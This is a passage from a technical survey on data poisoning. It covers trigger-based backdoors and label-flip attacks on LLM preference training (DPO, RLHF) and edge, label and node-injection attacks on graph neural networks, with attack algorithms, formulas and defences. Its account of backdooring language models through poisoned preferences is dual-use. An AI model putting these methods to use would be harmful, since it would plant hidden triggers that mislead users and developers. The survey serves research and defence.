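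The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is resistant. The attack increased how often Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla by only 5.61 points with the standard trigger, but by 93.62 points with the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode". The standard trigger may be harder to distinguish from ordinary conversation because people often ask chatbots what they think.

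Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted line is:

log f = 143.37q − 7.41

Here f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and q is the share of poisoned pairs. This formula seems to contradict their conclusion that even minimal poisoning can change a model substantially. If the logarithm is natural, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. The first point therefore raises the rate only from 0.06% to 0.25%, while 3% poison raises it to about 4.5%. The formula also can't hold as q keeps rising. The one for Llama-3-8b and Trump predicts a mention rate above 100% at 3% poison.

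In another test, the attack made Llama-2-7b less helpful when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell by 37.2 points with DPO and 37.7 with rDPO, a variant designed to tolerate wrong labels. Methods designed for random errors evidently don't always work against deliberate ones. With IPO, another variant, helpfulness fell by 29.5 points, but it also shifted by 21 points when the trigger was absent, compared with 12 for DPO.

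### The number of comparisons in theory

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to force a target policy, which was also the goal of the reward-poisoning attacks. They studied log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer equals the inner product of the answer's fixed features and the policy's parameters, plus a constant for each prompt. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the victim and can construct answers with any features.

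Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such features is a form of logistic regression, so the pull of each added comparison has the same upper limit, 0.278, as the poisons in Lu and colleagues' work on damaged classifiers. Without clean data, forcing a DPO policy to parameters at distance d from the reference takes about λd²/0.278 comparisons, where λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the reference. With λ = 1 and d = 10, that is about 360 comparisons.

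When the dataset also contains clean data, Nika and colleagues prove that an attack on either RLHF or DPO can succeed with a number of poisoned preferences that grows in proportion to the dataset's size. This is an upper bound on the number needed, so a more efficient attack might need fewer.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved a lower bound for an attacker who can only flip labels. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and let s be the probability that DPO's current policy implies for the recorded choice. The pair's gradient is −β(1 − s)v before the flip and βsv after it. Flipping the label therefore changes the gradient by βv, which does not depend on s, so the attacker can compute the effect of every flip before training starts. The attacker needs a set of flips whose effects add up to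 −g, where g is the total gradient of the clean data and penalty at the target parameters.

Each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and each flip contributes at most 2β. Reaching the target exactly therefore takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. The vector g is the sum of the gradients of all the comparisons, so duplicating the clean data roughly doubles this minimum. The number of flips needed grows with the dataset, as the number of poisons did for the two-means classifier but not for the 250-document backdoor.

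Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues tested two approximate methods. On 50 comparisons from the Reddit data, both methods found all seven flips of an attack the researchers had planted. Measured by total differences in probability, the retrained policy was about 0.012 from the target and about 0.224 from the clean policy. These tests confirm the calculation, but they were small, and planting the attack guaranteed that a solution existed.

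An attacker can also reduce the number of flips needed by choosing the most influential comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious annotator who cannot alter the answers. A reward model with fixed features depends on the labels only through sums weighted by the feature differences between paired answers, so many sets of labels produce the same model. With a single feature, flipping one pair whose answers differ by 3 units has the same effect as flipping three pairs that differ by 1. Kusaka and colleagues use convex optimisation to find the equivalent of any existing attack that needs the fewest flips. The reduction is largest when the reward model has few features compared with the number of comparisons.

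### Is direct training easier to poison?

Kusaka and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy in theory. But Nika and colleagues argue that DPO becomes less susceptible to poisoning than RLHF as the attacker's target policy moves farther from the reference policy. They prove that an attacker must add at least κ times as many comparisons to poison DPO as to poison RLHF, where κ increases with that distance.

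This result is of little use for large datasets. Ignoring the small error that the attacker tolerates, κ is positive only when λd²/0.278 exceeds n, the number of clean comparisons. With λ = 1 and the 44,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, d would have to exceed 110. Nika and colleagues consider large distances realistic because targets often differ greatly from the reference. Even if κ is positive, it must exceed 1 to prove that DPO needs more poison.

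The advantage also depends on how the penalties are defined. If both methods use the same features, their fitting problems differ only in the penalty on large parameters, which is 1/β² times as strong for DPO, or 100 times with β = 0.1. A developer could remove this difference by adjusting the penalties to match.

In experiments reported in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), however, backdoors weakened safety training with as little as 0.5% of the data poisoned under DPO, compared with at least 4% under RLHF with PPO. The two methods can share an optimum and still differ in this way, because real training may stop well short of it. DPO trains the policy directly on the poisoned answers, whereas in RLHF the poison must first mislead the reward model and then affect the policy through answers that the policy itself writes.

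*Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench* cannot settle the question because they tested different attacks. *Best-of-Venom* used RLHF without a trigger and also poisoned the fine-tuning data, while *PoisonBench* used DPO with a trigger and did not poison the fine-tuning data. Their poison shares of 1–4.6% and 3% are therefore not directly comparable, although they look similar.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

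A defender can use the same fixed gradient shifts as the attacker. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the defender sets an upper limit K on the number of flips and discards the K comparisons whose flips would change the gradient most. Flipping a label reverses the shift's direction without changing its length, so the defender can rank the comparisons without knowing which labels are false.

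The main test used 160,000 Reddit comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, a deliberately extreme amount. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, the ones this rule removes, trimming cut the policy's divergence from a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a target policy, reducing divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when the trimmed and untrimmed versions both had a penalty for moving away from the reference. With smaller attacks, discarding good data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the flips. The guarantees cover only log-linear policies and fail if the attacker makes more than K flips.

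Some training methods don't use preference labels. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to a prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and the model learns from their relative scores. This requires tasks whose answers a rule can check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that attackers have no outside preference labels to corrupt in GRPO. They can still poison it when untrusted computers generate the answers.

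## How a few edges poison a graph neural network

An attacker can poison a graph by changing only which records are connected, without altering the records themselves. A graph consists of items, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. In a citation graph, the nodes are scientific papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper also has features, such as the words in its abstract.

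The usual task is node classification. The victim knows the classes of a few nodes, such as the topics of 10% of the papers, and has to predict the others. Edges help because linked nodes tend to share a class. For example, papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. Researchers call this tendency homophily. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that used only the nodes' features was 56% accurate, while one that also used the edges was 80% accurate.

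### How the network uses edges

A graph neural network mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. Most attacks in this section target the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). The adjacency matrix A lists the edges: Aᵤᵥ is 1 if an edge joins nodes u and v, and 0 otherwise. Each layer computes:

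H′ = σ(ÂHW), where Âᵤᵥ = 1/√(nᵤnᵥ) if u and v are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise

H holds one row of features per node, W holds the trained weights, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. A node's degree is its number of edges, and nᵤ is the degree of u plus one, because each node also counts as its own neighbour. With two layers, a prediction can depend on any node up to two edges away.

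In transductive learning, training uses the whole graph, including the features and edges of unlabelled nodes, but adjusts the weights to lower the loss only on the labelled nodes. This removes the usual separation between poisoning and evasion, because a false edge at an unlabelled node changes the input the network uses to classify that node. If either end of the edge lies within two steps of a labelled node, the edge can also change the learned weights.

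### Outvoting the neighbours

A simplified network shows how many false edges an attacker might need. Suppose it gives each node a score, averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, and predicts the node's class from the sign of the average. The target and its d neighbours each score +1. The attacker links the target to k nodes that each score −1, so the average becomes:

(d + 1 − k)/(d + 1 + k)

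It turns negative when k reaches d + 2. A target with 2 neighbours therefore needs 4 false edges, and one with 20 neighbours needs 22.

A GCN uses weighted sums instead of plain averages, and neighbours with few edges count for more. Suppose the target's two neighbours have eight edges each, and the attacker connects the target to nodes that previously had one edge each. Each original neighbour has a relative weight of 1/√9, and each new one has a relative weight of 1/√3. With one GCN layer, the attacker then needs only 2 false edges, instead of the 4 required with a plain average.

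Both calculations hold the weights fixed, but retraining can change the scores in either direction. If it halved the scores of the target and its original neighbours to +0.5, the plain average would turn negative after 2 false edges rather than 4. If it instead halved the scores of the added nodes to −0.5, the attacker would need 7 false edges.

### Nettack: one node at a time

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which tries to make a network misclassify one chosen node. The attacker may add or remove edges and change binary features, such as whether a word appears in an abstract. Each change uses one unit of the attacker's budget.

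The attack makes the two-level problem manageable by choosing its changes on a simpler surrogate. Removing σ from a two-layer GCN lets the two weight matrices merge into one, so the class scores are Â²XW, where X holds the original features. For a target t with correct class y, the attacker wants to increase the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one:

gap = max over c ≠ y of [Â²XW]ₜ꜀ − [Â²XW]ₜᵧ

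The surrogate misclassifies the target when the gap is positive. The attack has these steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph, then keep W fixed.
2. List every edge or feature change that satisfies the constraints.
3. Compute the gap that each change would produce.
4. Make the change that produces the largest gap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 is fast because only one row of Â² affects the target, and most of that row's entries are zero. For each possible edge, the attacker can compute the new gap exactly by updating only the few entries that would change. A gradient would be less reliable because it describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas an edge is either present or absent. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients sometimes had the wrong sign. Features are easier because the gap is linear in X as long as the highest-scoring wrong class stays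 the same.

Greedy selection doesn't guarantee the best set of changes, because it can miss two edges that would work well together but look unpromising separately.

### What counts as an unnoticeable change

People cannot inspect a large graph by eye, so Zügner and colleagues replaced the pixel limits used for images with two statistical constraints. The first limits changes to the degree distribution, which in many real graphs roughly follows a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree. For each possible edge change, the attacker checks whether a single power law fits the old and new degrees almost as well as two separate ones. The threshold is so strict that the test would reject 95% of pairs of graphs whose degrees came from the same distribution.

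This constraint applies to the whole graph. An increase from two citations to six might draw attention to a paper, but it barely changes the distribution of citation counts across thousands of papers.

The second constraint concerns features. The attacker can delete any word from an abstract, but can add one only if it has often appeared alongside the words already there. For a node with the set of words S, the test for a new word i is:

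p(i) = (1/|S|) Σ over j in S of Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ

Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j have appeared together in some abstract, and dⱼ is the number of different words that have appeared with j. Words that appear with almost everything therefore contribute little to p(i). The attacker can add word i if p(i) is more than half of its largest possible value. Without this test, the attack added less plausible words, such as "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

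### Direct attacks and attacks through neighbours

In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own edges and features. In an influencer attack, they can change only those of other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few of the target's contacts. An influencer attack can work because a neighbour's false edges change the features that the first layer computes for that neighbour, and the second layer passes those features to the target.

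Attacking a node indirectly, through its neighbours, is much less efficient. Suppose the simplified network averages twice, and the target's two neighbours have no other edges. An attacker who can add edges only to those neighbours needs 13 edges to make the target's final score negative. Three edges are enough if the attacker can link the target directly to nodes that score −1 and already have eight neighbours each that also score −1.

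Zügner and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a graph of links between political blogs. The graphs had 1,222 to 2,810 nodes. The researchers chose 40 correctly classified targets in each of five random splits: the 10 the surrogate classified most confidently, the 10 least confidently, and 20 others. The budget was the target's degree plus two, as in the first worked example. For influencer attacks, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target.

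The table shows how many targets a GCN still classified correctly after retraining on the poisoned graph.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient-based, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, through neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The random attack often failed, even though it had enough edges to outnumber the target's original neighbours. This is probably partly because its false neighbours in Cora-ML came from six classes, so they did not all push the prediction toward the same wrong class. PolBlogs has only two classes, so every false neighbour pushed the prediction toward the other one, and random edges did more damage to the GCN.

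On Cora-ML, Nettack needed only about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify the target, but the budget allowed seven or eight for an average node, which has between five and six edges. Nodes with more than 100 edges were almost as vulnerable as the rest, with 5% still classified correctly, but the attacker was allowed more than 100 changes for each of them, so this result does not show that a few edges can defeat a well-connected node.

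The attack also transferred to other models. After direct attacks, DeepWalk, which learns from edges alone, correctly classified 2% of Cora-ML targets, and Column Networks, another graph neural network, correctly classified 17%. An attacker who knew only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest the target could still do substantial damage with a direct attack, but an influencer attack required knowing about 75% of the graph.

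Later researchers have kept Nettack as a point of comparison, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes it.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

Nettack chooses its edges without accounting for retraining. That works against a single target because the attacker can change its neighbourhood directly. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy cannot add false neighbours to every node, and can do more damage by changing the learned weights, which all the nodes share.

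Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, designed such an attack, now usually called Metattack. They treated the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting that developers normally choose to make training work well, and looked for changes that would make it work badly. To find them, they trained a surrogate from random weights for 100 steps of gradient descent, with momentum added, and differentiated back through all of them. Let θ₁₀₀ be the resulting weights and L the trained network's loss on the unlabelled nodes. The score for changing the pair u and v is then:

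score(u, v) = (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ) × ∂L(θ₁₀₀; A)/∂Aᵤᵥ

The first factor is 1 if the pair has no edge and −1 if it has one, so a high score always means that flipping the pair should raise the loss. The derivative includes the edge's direct effect on the predictions and its effect through every training step.

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the unlabelled nodes, so they first train a surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions instead. They then flip the highest-scoring pair that meets the degree constraint and doesn't cost any node its last edge. To choose the next edge, they retrain the surrogate from new random weights and repeat the calculation.

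The next table gives the GCN's error rate on unlabelled nodes after the attacker changed 5% of the edges. Only 10% of the nodes had labels.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Random edges between classes, random deletions within them | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient that ignores the effect on the weights | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack, loss on labelled nodes | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
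| Metattack, loss on unlabelled nodes | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

On Cora-ML, 5% of the edges is about 400, and the increase in error amounts to about 200 more misclassified nodes, or one for every two edges changed. With a budget of 1%, the error rate on Cora-ML rose only to 17.0%, but with 10% it reached 34.5%. On Citeseer, a 5% attack made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

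The attacker needs to see much of the graph. When Zügner and Günnemann restricted the attacker to a subgraph containing 30% of the nodes and changed 10% of the edges, the GCN's error rate rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML and hardly changed on Citeseer, at 28.7%.

### Bad edges or bad weights

To separate an edge's effect on the learned weights from its effect on prediction, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, trained weights on the clean and poisoned graphs, and tested each set of weights on both graphs.

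| Graph used for prediction | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% accuracy | 52% accuracy |
| Poisoned | 83% accuracy | 40% accuracy |

Metattack works mostly by corrupting the weights a network learns in training. Those weights seriously reduced accuracy even on the clean graph, while the poisoned edges did little harm to a network with clean weights. This explains why the gradient that ignored the weights achieved so little. Repairing the graph after training would restore only part of the lost accuracy unless the victim also retrained the network.

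It is less clear why these particular edges are so harmful. About 71% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added edges between nodes of different classes and another 15% deleted edges within a class, as one would expect if homophily helps the network. But the random attack in the earlier table made only those two kinds of change, using the true labels, and did much less damage. The added edges had a slight tendency to join distant nodes of low degree but otherwise looked much like ordinary edges.

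*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) has since applied the same idea to networks that predict missing edges instead of classes.

### Graphs with too many possible edges

Metattack computes a derivative for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that it could handle about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. A less demanding version, which adds up gradients during training without differentiating through the training process, raised the error rate on a graph of that size from 13.8% to 16.4% by changing 5% of the edges.

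Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoided storing all the pairs. For a citation graph of 169,343 papers, the full adjacency matrix would take 115 gigabytes, and they estimated that an attack using it would need about a terabyte. Their method, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), works on a small random block of pairs at a time:

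1. Choose a random block of node pairs and give each a probability of being flipped, starting near zero.
2. Change the probabilities by one gradient step that raises the victim's loss.
3. If they add up to more than the budget, reduce them all by the same amount and clip them to between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the pairs with the highest probabilities and replace the rest of the block, at least half of it, with new random pairs.
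5. After several hundred repetitions, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the probabilities.
6. Draw several sets of flips from the final probabilities and keep the most damaging set within the budget.

The attack doesn't have to examine every possible edge, because many different sets of edges do similar damage. On the graph of 169,343 papers, a block of 10 million pairs covered about 0.03% of the matrix and needed 4.3 gigabytes.

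Geisler and colleagues also found that many attacks on overall accuracy, including Metattack, maximise a poorly chosen loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.1% for a node that is already misclassified adds 2.3 to the loss but causes no new error. Lowering it from 55% to 45% in a two-class problem adds only 0.2 but changes the prediction. An attack that maximises average cross-entropy and can change only a few edges can therefore waste most of them on nodes the network already gets wrong. Losses that concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary sometimes doubled the damage. Geisler and colleagues measured this with the network's weights fixed, so it's uncertain how much Metattack would gain.

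### Test-time results and poisoning results

Most of the experiments by Geisler and colleagues, including all those below, measured test-time (evasion) attacks on networks trained on the clean graph, not poisoning. Changing 10% of the edges in the graph of 169,343 papers lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.6% to 23.5%. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy below 60%, about the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. They also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers and changed about 90% of the predictions. The network in that experiment computes each prediction from a short list of relevant nodes.

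Their poisoning results cover only attacks on single nodes. They chose edges for a test-time attack, added them to the graph, and retrained the victim model. The table shows how often the attack changed a GCN's prediction for the target node, with budgets given as a share of the node's degree.

| Graph | Budget | Fixed weights | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 25% | 38% | 46% |
| Cora-ML | 50% | 65% | 79% |
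| Cora-ML | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Citeseer | 25% | 42% | 53% |
| Citeseer | 50% | 66% | 78% |
| Citeseer | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| 169,343 papers | 25% | 92% | 82% |
| 169,343 papers | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| 169,343 papers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even the largest of these budgets is two edges fewer than the d + 2 in the plain-average example, yet the attacks nearly always succeeded. An attacker who can choose among thousands of nodes can evidently find some that have much more influence than an average neighbour.

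Retraining made the attacks more successful on the two small graphs and slightly less successful on the large one. Some of the increase may be due to chance. A quarter of the targets were the correctly classified nodes closest to the decision boundary, and retraining can change the predictions for such nodes even without an attack.

These experiments do not show how far poisoning could lower a model's overall accuracy on a large graph, because PR-BCD saves memory on edges but does not account for training. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PR-BCD inside poisoning attacks to reach larger graphs. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) suggests saving more memory by differentiating through only a few training steps, much as MetaPoison does for images. Zügner and Günnemann had already tried 10 steps instead of 100. At a budget of 5%, using 10 steps increased the GCN's error rate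 on Cora-ML from 24.5% to 29.7%, but reduced it on Citeseer from 34.6% to 29.9%.

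## When attacks on graph neural networks succeed

Whether a few false edges can change a node's predicted class depends first on how many edges the node already has. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues compared seven attacks, allowing each to change one to five edges per target node. For each graph, they chose 50 correctly classified targets: ten with the most edges, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margins, ten with the smallest margins, and ten at random. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

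On three citation graphs, the attacks worked well against nodes with few edges or small margins. But they changed the predictions for only 5–28% of the nodes with the most edges, even though the networks had no defences. Earlier researchers mostly chose targets as Nettack did, by margin or at random, which may leave out well-connected nodes and make attacks look stronger.

Nodes with many edges are harder to attack when the attacker can change a fixed number of edges, but not when that number is proportional to the node's degree (how many edges it has). When Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues set a proportional limit in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the success rate no longer depended on degree. Changing one edge of a node with one edge worked about as often as changing five edges of a node with five. Attacks on overall accuracy did not focus on low-degree nodes either.

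Attacks on single nodes can also work in larger graphs. Ngo and colleagues tested SGA, an attack that searches only a small region around the target, on a graph of 169,343 papers. After retraining on the poisoned graph, a GCN misclassified 37% of targets when the attacker changed one edge and 59% with five changed edges. GraphSAGE, another graph neural network, misclassified 40% and 75%, although it had been the most resistant undefended network on the small citation graphs. Only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit, so computing time is the obstacle for most methods on large graphs.

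### Graphs whose linked nodes differ

Citation graphs have high homophily. In Cora-ML, about 80% of edges join papers in the same class. In heterophilous graphs such as Squirrel and Chameleon, linked nodes often belong to different classes, so a new neighbour from another class is not unusual. The next table shows how often a retrained GCN misclassified the target after Ngo and colleagues changed a single edge. FGA changes the edges with the largest gradients, and the simple baseline chooses edges using only node degrees and features.

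| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33% | 36% | 3% | 8% |
| FGA | 30% | 32% | 64% | 66% |
| PR-BCD | 33% | 34% | 70% | 65% |
| Simple baseline | 15% | 16% | 35% | 36% |

Nettack was the best attack on the citation graphs but nearly useless on Squirrel and Chameleon, so a network that resists Nettack on a heterophilous graph may still be easy to attack with other methods. The high success rates of FGA and PR-BCD there are surprising because Squirrel has about 42 edges per node and Chameleon about 16, compared with fewer than two in Cora.

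Additional edges helped the attacker less on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones. Averaged over all seven attacks and four undefended networks, going from one edge to five raised the share of targets misclassified from 34% to 47% on heterophilous graphs and from 28% to 52% on homophilous ones.

### Where the labels are

A false edge can change a GCN's learned weights only if it is near a labelled node. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) found that this biases Metattack, so that most of the edges it changes have at least one labelled end.

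The paper's own attack, Metacon, trains the surrogate with an additional loss that includes unlabelled nodes. Without this loss, the attack is the same as Metattack and much weaker. Adding a different loss that also involves unlabelled nodes, by training the surrogate to reconstruct the graph's edges, made Metattack less effective, so involving unlabelled nodes isn't enough by itself.

*A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) tested label propagation, a method that passes known labels along edges, and found that false labels affected predictions less when more nodes were labelled. An unlabelled node can then receive correct labels along other paths.

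Attackers may need good labels. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor in which the attacker trains a separate model to choose which nodes to poison. Hiding some of the labels reduced the attack's success less than replacing them with wrong ones or removing them mainly from the attacker's target class.

### Flipping labels

An attacker who works as a data labeler or contributes to a shared training project may be able to change labels but not edges. Graph datasets often have few labels, so each can matter a lot. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, tried every possible label flip on a tiny version of Cora-ML. The most damaging single flip lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81% to 64%.

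They also found that earlier experiments had tested attacks under unrealistic conditions. Most of the problems concern the validation set (the labelled nodes that a developer keeps out of training to choose settings) or the way researchers selected labelled nodes.

| Earlier practice | Problem |
|---|---|
| 500 validation labels but only 140 training labels | A developer with that many labels would train on most of them |
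| Reporting no variation between data splits | Results depend heavily on which few nodes have labels |
| Testing only ordinary networks | Methods designed for wrong labels can resist some attacks |
| Using equally many labels from each class | Randomly chosen labels follow the real class sizes |
| Using default training settings | Developers usually tune them |
| Keeping all validation labels clean | A developer with clean labels could train on those alone |

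Choosing labelled nodes at random weakened the optimised attacks by up to 17 percentage points. These attacks often flipped labels between the largest classes, and random selection gives those classes more labels. Trying just 20 combinations of settings also recovered much of the lost accuracy. After this tuning, MG, an attack previously reported to have the best results, did no better than random label flips at budgets of 5% and 15%.

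One of the corrections, poisoning the validation labels as well, made every attack stronger. Together, however, the corrections reduced the damage from one leading attack on Cora-ML by about nine points.

Lingam and colleagues then designed stronger attacks. One replaces the network with a linear model fitted by least squares, whose scores for the unlabelled nodes are:

scores = X̂ᵤ(X̂ₗᵀX̂ₗ + λI)⁻¹X̂ₗᵀH

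X̂ contains the node features after two rounds of averaging over neighbours. X̂ᵤ contains its rows for unlabelled nodes, and X̂ₗ contains its rows for labelled nodes. H contains the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The attacker controls only H, so the effects of separate label flips add up.

Suppose there are two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and five labelled nodes contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 to a target's score. The total is 1, so the model predicts the positive class. Flipping a node's label reverses the sign of its contribution. The most damaging flip, of the node that contributes 0.4, lowers the score only to 0.2, so the attacker needs a second flip. Flipping the node that contributes 0.3 as well lowers the score to −0.4, which changes the prediction.

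Attacking many targets is harder because a flip that lowers one score may raise another. But Lingam and colleagues proved that an ordinary linear program finds the best set of flips for this linear model. Their attacks on real graph neural networks were up to eight points stronger than the best earlier attack.

Attacks were often stronger when they could swap labels only between two classes, although this gave the attacker fewer options. One likely reason is that the wrong labels in a class are then all the same. If 60% of a class's labels are wrong but spread evenly over six other classes, the correct label is still the most common, at 40% to 10% for each of the others. If the same 60% all belong to one other class, they outnumber the correct labels.

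Defences against label poisoning have received less attention than defences against false edges. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) combines a method for detecting suspicious labels with training on deliberately flipped ones.

### How the victim chooses its settings

Tuning helped the victims in the label-poisoning tests, but its effect on attacks that change edges is less consistent. Ngo and colleagues found that tuned networks were generally more vulnerable than networks with fixed settings on two citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, but that tuning sometimes made networks more resistant on a third, PubMed. For one combination of attack and network, the misclassification rate differed by an average of 15 points.

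This difference may come partly from when the settings were tuned. Ngo and colleagues chose settings on the clean graph and kept them when they retrained on the poisoned one, whereas Lingam and colleagues let the victim tune after the labels had changed. A developer who tunes after the attack can choose settings that limit the damage, if the validation labels are informative enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose settings for resistance to attack, which made both the ordinary GCN and most defended networks more robust without reducing their accuracy on clean data.

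### Injecting new nodes

Rewiring a graph may require control over other people's accounts or publications. Creating a new account or publishing a new paper is often easier, and it lets the attacker choose the new node's features and edges.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a linear network with fixed weights, the best injection attack can do at least as much damage as the best attack on existing nodes with the same budget. The attacker can replace a false edge between two nodes with a new node linked to both, choose the new node's features to reproduce the edge's effect on the target, and then adjust them to do more damage.

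Suppose each node has two features, x and y, each between −3 and 3, and its score is x − y. The target and its two neighbours all have features (2, 1), so each scores 1. In the simplified averaging network described earlier, the attacker would need four existing nodes with scores of −1 to change the prediction. One injected neighbour with features (−3, 3), at the limits of the range, is enough because its score is −6.

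However, the injected node's features are very different from the target's. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for features pointing in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, is −0.32. A defence that deletes edges between nodes with a similarity below 0.5 would remove the edge between these two. An attacker could use (1, 3) instead, which has a similarity of 0.71, but its score is only −2, so the attacker would need two nodes.

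Chen and colleagues found the same problem in real graphs. As an attack optimised the injected nodes' features, they became less and less like the nodes around them, and simple filters removed most of the damage. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's loss. They measured a node's homophily as the similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

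hᵤ = cos(Xᵤ, Σ Xⱼ/√(dⱼdᵤ))

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node u, and d is a node's degree. The attacker minimises the original attack loss minus λ times the average homophily of the injected nodes. A larger λ produces nodes that resemble their neighbours more but do less damage to an undefended network.

The table shows the highest accuracy that any similarity-based defence kept against two injection attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. PGD here links the injected nodes at random and optimises their features, while TDGIA uses a rule to choose vulnerable nodes.

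| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | 169,343 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 75% | 93% | 71% |
| PGD | 83% | 75% | 85% | 68% |
| PGD with homophily term | 53% | 69% | 79% | 55% |
| TDGIA | 83% | 75% | 88% | 64% |
| TDGIA with homophily term | 57% | 61% | 75% | 49% |

The filters had looked successful mainly because the attacks were not designed to counter them. Stronger combinations of defences, including adversarial training and normalisation of each layer's output, still kept accuracy on Cora at 75% or higher against every attack tested.

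All these results are for test-time attacks, and Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover retraining. *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024) tested its attack both at test time and as poisoning.

Poisoning can also succeed when users protect their privacy by adding random noise to their data before sharing it. *Devil's Hand* (2025) attacked such systems on six datasets and lowered accuracy by more than 10% on average for each of three kinds of graph neural network. The damage grew with the number of genuine nodes the attacker could influence.

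### Defences against attackers who know them

Researchers designed many early defences around the changes that known attacks tended to make to a graph. Nettack tends to join nodes with dissimilar features, so Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes that share few features, and GNNGuard gives such edges little or no weight in each layer. Nettack also tends to disturb the weaker patterns in the adjacency matrix, so SVD-GCN uses an approximation of the matrix that keeps only the strongest ones. ProGNN learns a cleaner graph while it trains the network.

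Papers on these defences usually tested them with attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defences from a survey of 49 and attacked each one with full knowledge of how it worked. Against Jaccard-GCN, the attack only had to avoid edges that the filter would delete, and its first working version took about half an hour to develop.

Breaking the SVD-GCN defense took three days. SVD-GCN uses a low-rank approximation of the graph, which preserves changes around well-connected nodes, so the attacker added edges there. On the Cora-ML dataset, changing 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 24%. Against GNNGuard, another defense, the attacker connected nodes with similar features and deleted more of the existing edges.

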